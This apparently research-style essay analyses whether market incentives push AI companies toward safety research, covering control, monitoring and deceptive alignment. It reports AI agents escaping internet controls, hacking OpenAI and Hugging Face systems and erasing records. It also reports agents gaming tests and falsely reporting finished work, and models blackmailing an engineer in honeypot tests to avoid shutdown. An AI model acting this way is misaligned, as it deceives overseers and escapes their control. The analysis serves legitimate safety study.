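In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They did this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to help outside funders avoid duplicating company research. For each topic, they asked whether research on it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

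| Topic | Papers | A company's reasons for or against studying it |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes assistants more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Helps engineers improve models and attracts technical staff |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows sales to customers who need high reliability |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it could make agents less useful |
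| Honesty | 3 | Customers want answers they can rely on |
| Safety by design | 2 | Speculative, with no benefit to current products |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could bring bad publicity and legal trouble |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control | 0 | Could allow the use of models that may be misaligned |

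A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, like the 56 in *AuditBench*. *Safety by design* means building AI in new ways that make its safety easier to prove, including agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, safety by design and the safety of interacting AI systems. They thought companies would take up control if outsiders first showed that it worked.

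Several Anthropic researchers worked on *AuditBench*, so at least one company has kept building model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic researchers pioneered the method and might continue even against the company's commercial interests. Their analysis deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders, which might matter less as the money at stake grows. It is therefore a better guide to what a purely commercial company would do than to what Anthropic will do.

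*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked at a wider range of harms, comparing 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical use or the companies' own legal liabilities. The study found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so it probably missed some.

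Companies thus seem to neglect some current harms as well as distant problems. Fear of lawsuits may contribute to both. Liability gives companies a reason to make their products safer, but it can also discourage them from looking for faults. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of how people use a product can reveal harms for which its maker is liable. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own model organisms had shown how its products could go wrong.

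Publications are an incomplete record of what companies do. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (Finke, 2026) found that safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers replied that the count had missed a separate blog where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. One objected that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. If they publish safety research more freely, safety will make up more of their publications than of their work.

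### What outside funders should leave to companies

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), an earlier paper from the same institute, advises governments and charities that fund alignment research. The same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful, and companies already have strong reasons to make their models useful. Guest and colleagues therefore recommended funding the work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much usefulness it adds. Money spent on other work may only replace what a company would have spent.

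It is not always clear which work this is. Guest and colleagues suggested honesty research as an example, but noted that some of it would be very useful commercially. Delaney and colleagues, including Guest, later expected companies to do more honesty research for that reason. A funder with a large budget will also use up the best opportunities and have to fund work with a less favourable ratio.

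Guest and colleagues warned that safety research can do harm by making a model just safe enough to release. As an invented example, suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion and benefit everyone else by another $1 billion. The model's expected harm is $20 billion, and the company would bear a tenth of it. The company doesn't release the model, because its $2 billion share of the harm exceeds its profit. Now suppose safety researchers cut the expected harm to $8 billion. The company's share falls to $0.8 billion and it releases the model, although the harm to the world is $6 billion greater than the benefit. Further research that cut the harm below $2 billion would solve this problem, and so would a regulator who could block the release.

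### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. About 700 agents took part, and some tried to delete or alter records of what they had done, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion.

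OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented this. According to its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the models' tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of their dangerous actions. Even if a test of hacking ability requires a model that does not refuse to hack, the model can still be monitored. Commercial incentives had helped produce good safeguards for customers, but they did not lead OpenAI to use them on an internal test.

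On August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a much broader response. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also now required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its more capable models with tools, whereas before it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

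OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitored, which is much less than 20% of the company's total. If those models used 30% of OpenAI's computing, monitoring them would add about 6% to the total. The company also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems.

Monitoring takes some computing away from capability research, which may have a further safety benefit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take computing for safety either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also delays more dangerous models, with the benefits and risks described earlier. Gan also notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI had disbanded the team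 responsible by September 2024, and Delaney and colleagues could not tell whether the team's work would continue. Monitoring may be easier to fund than research for systems that do not yet exist, because it protects the company now.

In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers, whose business it competes for with Anthropic.

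### Why OpenAI acted

OpenAI's staff had signs of trouble well before the public did. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Within six weeks of the attack in July, OpenAI had paused some of its most important training and was paying for far more monitoring. The public failure seems to have changed the company's behavior more than the private warnings did.

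There are other explanations. The attack was more serious than what the team saw in May, and the worrying results about Astra came between the two. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also committed in its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, to pause development if a model reached the critical level (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Part of the response may therefore have come from a rule written long before the attack.

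Such rules had been getting weaker. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence from before the attack. None got better than a D+ for existential safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. OpenAI may have found it easier to keep its remaining promise because so many people were watching.

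Several other pressures arrived at about the same time:

- **Liability.** Fifteen state attorneys general demanded more information about the attack, and Alabama's issued a subpoena.
- **Regulation.** Members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.
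- **Reputation.** Businesses that let OpenAI's agents into their systems had a new reason to worry about what the agents might do there.
- **Self-protection.** The agents had read hundreds of OpenAI's own stored secrets, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- **Staff conviction.** Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the situation called for "extreme caution".

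All five would push OpenAI in the same direction, so we can't tell from its response how much each mattered. The closest thing to a test of conviction alone came in May and June, when some staff knew about a problem that the public did not. The evaluation continued, but those staff may not have had the authority to stop it or known how serious the problem was.

Comparing OpenAI with other companies does not settle the matter either. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies may have responded differently because some incidents were more severe than others or because their safeguards differed.

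The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI will act before the public sees a failure, because its own tests found the problem. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision, particularly after that summer's events, because customers have obvious reasons to avoid an agent that lies about its work and ignores its limits. OpenAI could act early only because it had tests for deception and overreach, so the people who built those tests deserve some of the credit.

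### Following instructions and having good values

Pachocki divides alignment research into two kinds. *Goal alignment* concerns whether a model tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, which includes following the right instructions when they conflict and working out what people want. *Value alignment* concerns whether a model holds general principles and applies them sensibly when its goals are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. He calls goal alignment "extremely practically relevant", but he usually means value alignment when he talks about the field's long-term importance.

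Customers pay directly for goal alignment, including the kind OpenAI's instruction training produces. Some value alignment is also worth paying for, especially as agents work for longer without supervision. Nobody can list everything an agent must not do during a week of work, so customers have to rely on the agent's judgement.

According to Pachocki, the agents in the Hugging Face attack respected a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them. Those values had not carried over to a situation that differed from their training. The attack was expensive for OpenAI, so it now has a stronger commercial reason to work on this problem than it had in June.

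How much a customer will pay for safety depends on who suffers when an AI model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of the AI industry in which businesses bear some of the costs when the AI they use is unsafe. They will therefore pay more for safer AI, which gives developers a reason to invest in safety. Competition among these businesses generally increases that investment. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the people AI could harm are not customers.

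Suppose a customer gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year. The agent misunderstands one task in 100, and each mistake costs the customer $50, for a total of $500 a year. Each task also carries a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will do something that costs strangers $10 million, so the expected harm to strangers is $10,000 a year. If the customer would have to pay only 1% of that harm, they would spend up to $500 a year to prevent the misunderstandings but only up to $100 to prevent the disasters, although the disasters do 20 times as much expected harm.

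Stricter liability would narrow this gap, as would visible accidents that made customers more careful. Pachocki also wants models to keep human values whether or not they think anyone is supervising them. Customers mostly judge a model by behaviour they can see, so it is unclear whether their spending will fund work on goals that a model hides.

### Whether outside work lets companies do less

In September 2026, an argument circulated among safety researchers and funders that they should judge their work by its effect on what everyone else does. The argument included two ways useful research might change very little in the end.

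A company will keep paying for safety work until a little more would cost it more than it gains. If outsiders donate some of the same work, the company needs to do that much less itself, and the total stays the same as long as they donate less than the company wants. For example, a company that wants 100 units of safety work and receives 20 for free will do 80. One more outside researcher doing the same work then adds nothing to the total, even if her research is excellent and the company uses all of it.

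The second argument is that an alarming but limited accident makes companies, governments and the public take the risks more seriously and respond with more safety work, so research that prevents such accidents also removes some of the pressure to do more. On this view, preventing small failures might be slightly harmful if a large one would have led to an international treaty. The argument supports political advocacy, research on verifying treaties, and ambitious alignment research that companies would not do themselves. It still leaves a use for safety staff inside companies, because people who care about the worst outcomes are less likely to hide a problem just to improve a test score.

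The first mechanism works best for donated work that a company can simply subtract from its own plans, such as an audit of one particular model. Many outside researchers produce methods instead, and a new method makes every later audit cheaper. Suppose that each 1% fall in the cost of safety leads a company to do about e% more of it. If a new method halves the cost, the amount of safety work is multiplied by 2^e and the company's spending by 2^(e − 1):

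| e | Change in safety work | Change in company spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

In the first row, outside work changes only the company's costs. In the second row, the company spends less on safety but still ends up with more safety, so a fall in its spending would not prove that the outside work was wasted. The studies of medicine and defence described earlier often found that public research led to more private research. They suggest something closer to the last row, but mostly for research that companies could profit from.

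Nobody has measured e for AI safety. It could be near zero for a company that releases each model as soon as it passes a fixed standard, because better methods would make releases earlier instead of safer. But standards can rise as methods improve. OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training in August 2026. Regulators also have to consider what is possible. Delaney and colleagues recount that China's 2023 draft rules required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", and that the final version dropped this requirement, probably because no developer could comply. If outside researchers had known how to make models truthful, it might have survived.

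The response to the Hugging Face attack also suggests that companies use some outside work as well as their own. OpenAI (2026) brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about control, and it was written by researchers at Redwood, not at any of the three companies. One of the Redwood researchers' proposals was to have a weaker, trusted model check the work of a stronger one. OpenAI's new monitoring loosely resembles this, using simple detectors that pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. That fits the forecast that companies would take up control once outsiders had shown it was promising, although OpenAI might have developed its monitoring without the outside research.

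Outsiders can add to a company's safety work only if the company lets them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers "have to stay on their good side". Because a company controls access, it can use outside testing to improve its reputation without giving testers enough time to find much.

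The summer's events support the second mechanism better than the first, since OpenAI did much more after a public failure than after private warnings. But pressure improves safety only if somebody knows what to do. OpenAI could extend its monitoring within weeks because the basic methods already existed.

Safety research can also make failures more visible. In September one of OpenAI's agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to consult a public chatbot. The new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models and announced what had happened. Researchers who improve detection may therefore increase the pressure on companies, while those who only prevent small failures reduce it. So new researchers have some reason to work on tests, monitoring and accident investigations rather than on another method for making a commercial model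 behave.

Letting small failures happen is also a risky way to get attention. Even on its own terms, the argument for it stops applying once AI systems could take control, because the next failure might be irreversible. Nobody knows when that will be, and someone who starts training as a safety researcher now may not produce much before then.

Finally, outside research can affect how fast companies develop AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose their pace of development while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Faster safety research makes it easier for them to agree to a safe pace because they have to slow down less. If safety research advances at 30% of their top speed, staying safe means giving up 70% of that speed, but if it advances at 80%,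 they give up only 20%. But the companies may still race, however close safety research comes to their top speed, because a company that slows down alone is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

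## Deceptive alignment and the claim that markets will not address it

Some people who worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to serve hidden goals, claim that commercial incentives will never fix it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Customers pay for behaviour they can observe.
2. A deceptively aligned model behaves well whenever people can observe it and act on what they see.
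3. Its hidden goals therefore cost the developer no sales.
4. If a symptom does appear, a change that hides the symptom wins back as many customers as one that removes the cause.
5. So a company that cares only about profit has no reason to find the hidden goals or remove them.

Step 4 depends on how likely the problem is to come back. Suppose customers notice an agent misreporting its work, and the company stands to lose $100 million in sales. A patch that stops the misreporting costs $5 million, while finding and removing the cause costs $50 million. Either one saves the sales, so the patch is $45 million cheaper at first. But if the patch leaves a 20% chance of a public failure costing $300 million, the expected loss of $60 million brings its total cost to $65 million, and the full repair is the better choice. If the chance is only 2%, the total is $11 million and the patch is better.

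Deceptive alignment probably looks more like the 2% case. A model that waits for the right moment might misbehave only once, long after the patch. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, however much its model harms everyone else.

### What customers can see

People who trust the market more reply that models already mislead their users, and that this is expensive. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes many examples from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He asked one agent to change how a large program ran. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and the existing tests passed only because the code they tested hadn't changed. Another agent ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages, and reported that the job was done. He saw Opus 4.6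 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks.

The agents usually admitted these problems when he asked directly, and he doesn't think they had a secret plan. He suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade rewarded them for seeming to succeed. He also gave them unusually difficult work with little supervision, so most customers would see fewer of these faults.

Customers have a reason to complain about such faults, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year companies would greatly reduce the behaviour he saw, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually eliminate it.

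Another reply came from an online discussion of whether alignment is profitable. One person argued that the largest future revenues will come from agents that do office work for businesses, which need to trust an agent but don't need it to be entertaining. This person thought that poor alignment was probably already the biggest obstacle to selling such agents. Companies have also put much more work into performance and cost, so the easier remaining improvements may be in alignment. Someone else objected that a company would still earn more by making its models faster, cheaper or more engaging, and that research on *scheming* (pretending to cooperate while pursuing hidden goals) was unlikely to be profitable.

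Business customers surely don't want agents that scheme, but they can't tell which agents do. Suppose a trustworthy agent is worth $100 to a customer and an untrustworthy one is worth $40. If the customer thinks half of all agents are trustworthy and can't tell them apart, either kind is worth $70 to them. A company that spends $20 per customer on making its agent trustworthy can still charge only $70, so it loses the $20. It would recover the money only if it could prove to customers that its agent was trustworthy.

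The people who build AI share the risk, but as with other severe risks, they will probably still do less safety research than everyone else would want.

Employees can also influence companies whose offers they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice at the company. He asks them to tell the companies they rejected, and says that once a few people have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and compares it to a market.

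He is describing his own company's strategy, so he may overrate it. But recruits can question a company's researchers in detail, which few customers can do. Recruits can therefore reward a serious search for hidden goals even if it never improves the product. They still can't tell whether the search has found everything.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a commercial incentive. Greenblatt does not count publicity, outside pressure or the effect of safety work on hiring and morale. By that definition, Amodei's example gives companies a reason to do safety work, but not a commercial one.

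### Why fixing the symptoms may not be enough

Pressure to remove visible faults might leave hidden goals in place, or even favour them. Greenblatt points out that companies select models in two stages. Training rewards whatever gets a good score, which can include gaming the score. Companies then keep the training methods whose finished models behave best in use. Together, the two stages favour a model that games its training but doesn't do so in front of customers.

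A scheming model would fit this description, since its goals would give it reason to score well in training and look trustworthy afterwards. A model that had merely learned to behave differently in the two settings would fit it too. Greenblatt's argument is a reason to worry about commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure has produced a scheming model.

How companies fix the visible faults also matters. AI companies want to automate their own research, and agents that only seem to succeed are bad at it. Greenblatt expects companies to solve the problem to a significant extent for that reason, and considers four ways they might do it:

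| How companies make their research agents reliable | Effect on safety work that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Collect better training data for capability research that is fairly easy to verify | May help little |
| Concentrate on research goals that are easy to score | No help |
| Improve supervision of work on which experts mostly agree | Helps with some of it |
| Find general methods that make good behaviour carry over to new tasks | Solves most or all of the problem, unless the models are scheming |

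Only the general methods would fix the problem for safety research as a whole. Greenblatt expects even these to do little against scheming by default, though very strong ones might help. Overall, he thinks commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch".

### Experiments on training against misconduct

Experiments can partly answer whether removing a symptom also removes its cause. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and that some, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this in its own models.

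The main tests were *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained the model on those. This helped surprisingly little. They then told the assistant to think carefully about its principles while it wrote the example answers, and removed that instruction before training. These answers tended to include the reasons for behaving well, and training on them worked much better.

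Finally, they tried examples in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The AI has nothing to gain in these conversations and takes no action. The table measures training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| What the model trained on | Amount of text | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Examples of refusing the bait | 30 million tokens | 15% |
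| Refusals that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of honeypots with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Most of its effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

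The more important difference appeared outside the honeypots, in Kutasov and colleagues' automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots lowered the honeypot score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did better on both. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots and almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

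This is good evidence for step 4 of the argument. A company that cared only about the honeypot score could have used the wrong method and stopped at 1%. Its model would have been little better in other respects, and the company could not have used its best-known test to find this out. But the experiment also counts against the idea that the easier fix is always the shallow one, because the training that carried over best needed the least text, though writing that text well took a lot of experimentation.

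Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with a more indirect method. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. In the best case, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through further training by trial and error.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with training of this kind. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs. The documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse on tests similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of conversations and agents, the two sets of documents produced about the same scores. Anthropic may have got a better result because its further training also aimed at harmlessness,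 which might preserve good behaviour better than training on reasoning does. The two companies also used different documents and models.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. This is useful if a company knows how its documents affect a model's values. It also means that good alignment training doesn't determine those values by itself.

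Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic by December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe new failures, with leading models working as agents sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. Kutasov and colleagues found a method that does better than training on the test, but one success with Claude doesn't mean that companies can rely on good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

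None of these experiments removed a goal that a model was successfully hiding. The models in the honeypots misbehaved in front of the testers and often explained why. A deceptively aligned model that recognised the test would have refused to blackmail anyone and got a perfect score. Better values might stop hidden goals from forming, but the honeypots can't test this. Kutasov and colleagues also doubt that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

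### Is alignment happening by default?

If companies' ordinary methods already produce models with good goals, it matters much less whether the market can detect hidden ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that this is mostly what has happened. He thinks models learn what people consider good and bad from the text they are first trained on, and that later training easily pushes them towards the good.

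As evidence, Garriga-Alonso says that apparent misconduct often turns out to be a misunderstanding. In one experiment, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade and covered it up. He thinks the agent had correctly guessed what the managers were hinting at. It almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the instructions strongly encouraged them. He also cites a study in which training a model against a lie detector cut its lies from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working throughout.

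Readers disagreed about how honest models are in practice. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long document. It invented some, then invented more when he insisted on real ones. He thought it had chosen answers that would please him, while others called it an ordinary error. Another reader pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, although it had been told to report the problem instead.

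Garriga-Alonso's main answer to fears of deceptive alignment was that models wrote out their reasoning and were not yet clever enough to hide a plot in it. Nobody had seen one planning to take over the world, so he saw no reason to expect such plans to appear suddenly. This argument was reasonable in 2025 but has become weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hide what they had done. This fits poorly with his description of models as nice and somewhat naive, though it doesn't show that the agents had hidden long-term goals.

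Other researchers have become more optimistic, though few go as far. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency used to put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 40–50%. He now puts it at 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks it helps that companies can improve their safeguards a little with each model. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet.

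David Wheaton has made a more specific argument that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely to arise by default. He thinks a model needs four things before it can be deceptively aligned:

- goals about the outside world;
- goals that extend beyond the current training exercise;
- an understanding of what its trainers want;
- an awareness that it is in training, and that its behaviour will affect how training changes it.

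The risk of deceptive alignment depends heavily on whether a model learns what its trainers want before or after it develops long-term goals of its own. A model that has read much of the internet already understands what "follow instructions" and "behave ethically" mean. If it learns what its trainers want first, training can make their goal its own, and it then has no reason to deceive them.

Wheaton also thinks training is unlikely to produce long-term goals by accident. Training makes many small changes and keeps those that immediately improve the score. Deception is worthwhile only for a model that has long-term goals and knows it is in training, so a small change toward just one of these would not improve the score by enabling deception.

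This argument depends on how companies train models. Wheaton assumed that they would start with short tasks and that models would learn little about their own situation from the internet. Models can now often detect when they are being tested, so they have some of that awareness whether or not training favoured it as a means of deception. Companies also want agents that can pursue a goal for days. Greenblatt thinks companies may start training them on real work for customers, which could teach the agents to pursue results far beyond a single exercise. Wheaton's argument about the order in which models learn things can still hold, because models still learn very early what people want, but these two changes make a figure below 1% look overconfident.

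His figure also excludes models that try to get high scores by cheating or manipulation but have no other hidden goal, which Wheaton considers a separate problem. Greenblatt's complaints are mostly about something close to that problem, so both could be right.

Their disagreement still greatly affects how much deception research is worth. A research programme that halved the chance of a catastrophe from deceptive alignment would remove half a percentage point of risk if that chance were 1%, but ten points if it were 20%.

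In another forum post, someone divided "alignment by default" according to what it would take to succeed, and gave rough probabilities:

- Ordinary training techniques are enough: 15%.
- Ordinary techniques aren't enough, but market incentives are: 30%.
- Markets aren't enough, but conventional government policy is: 20%.
- The world needs something more unusual: 35%.

These add up to a 45% chance that companies will solve alignment without government help. One reader asked why customers' preferences should add so much when developers already don't want to be killed by their own products. Another thought that regulation, not the market, makes products safe, and that regulation might be too slow if AI improves quickly.

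The numbers are one person's guesses about alignment in general, and deceptive alignment is probably one of the parts that markets handle worst. Still, they help show how much the value of an additional safety researcher depends on trusting the market. If she is useful only where ordinary techniques and markets fail, her expected value under these figures is 45% lower than if those techniques and markets always failed. That change is smaller than the fourfold differences caused by disagreements about how to count outside work.

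### What "never" could mean

The claim that markets will never address deceptive alignment could mean that companies won't study it, that they won't study it enough, or that they won't be able to tell whether they have solved it.

Companies do study deceptive alignment. Kutasov and colleagues worked on honeypots because Anthropic's own checks during training had found a problem. Lindsey's team is working on ways to catch misbehaviour that models don't reveal in their outputs or written reasoning, and it has moved from long-term research towards work it expects to be useful within 18 months. OpenAI tests whether its models conceal obstacles that keep them from finishing a task. These examples disprove the claim that companies won't work on the problem, but much of this work is dedicated safety research done inside companies, so it doesn't show that they would do the same for profit alone.

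Market incentives probably won't lead companies to study deceptive alignment enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that worsens the risks. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

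So a company can considerably increase its effort without an accident forcing it to. But the decision also suggests that its chief executive thought its earlier effort was inadequate. Amodei now wants laws that would let regulators block the training of dangerous models. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, so his support doesn't prove that voluntary effort will fail. Stuart Russell, an AI professor with no model to sell, reached a similar view. Transformer reports that he told an audience that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer".

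Because of this gap, Greenblatt suggests that dedicated researchers leave the faults that annoy programmers to the companies, which will probably fix them anyway, and work on tasks so hard to check that experts disagree about the answers. Where companies do have a commercial reason to act, he thinks persuading them to move staff from capability research may achieve more than doing the work for them.

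The claim that companies can't tell whether they have solved the problem is the hardest to answer. Greenblatt points out that if AIs were scheming without getting caught, it would look as if alignment were easy. People could be confident that it really was easy only if models weren't yet capable of hiding their scheming. He thinks sloppy, overconfident work is a more likely problem than scheming when AI first takes over AI research, but he would worry much more about scheming if models began to think in ways that people can't read.

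A simple calculation shows what tests can contribute. Let h be the chance that an honest model passes a test, and d the chance that a deceptively aligned one does. If a model passes n independent tests, then

odds that it is deceptive = odds before testing × (d/h)^n

Suppose people start with a 10% suspicion that a model is deceptive (odds of 1 to 9), and honest models pass each test 99% of the time (h = 0.99). If deceptive models pass 70% of the time, ten passes reduce the suspicion to about 0.35%. If deceptive models pass 97% of the time, ten passes reduce it to about 8%. If they pass as often as honest models, the suspicion stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

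Kutasov and colleagues consider training on honeypots risky because training on a test can raise d without making the model more honest. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so ten passes may be little better evidence of honesty than one.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company has to rely on proxies because it can't test a model in every possible situation. It warns that newer models may easily recognise a test that seemed realistic to older ones. Yet recognising a test doesn't always make models behave better. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still informative. This is reassuring about the models OpenAI studied, but a comparison with ordinary use can't show what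 a model would do in a rare situation that it was waiting for.

A nonprofit or a government would find it just as hard to detect hidden goals, so the problem isn't simply a market failure. Commercial incentives make it worse because a company earns more if it interprets unclear evidence favourably. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than he expected from Anthropic's published assessments. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measures, and thinks commercial bias may also have contributed.

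If dedicated researchers found a reliable test for hidden goals, it could change these incentives much as early measures of success did in cancer research. The test would stay useful only as long as developers didn't train on it, so an outside group might have to keep it secret. An outside group could do this more easily under the arrangement Anthropic adopted in 2026, which gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

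## Agent foundations and the claim that no product needs it

Companies lose money when their models visibly deceive people, so they have some reason to study deception. They have much less reason to study agent foundations, the theory of what it means for an agent that is part of its world to have goals, make decisions and reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that did the most to develop the subject, deliberately picked problems that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve.

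### An agent and its smarter successor

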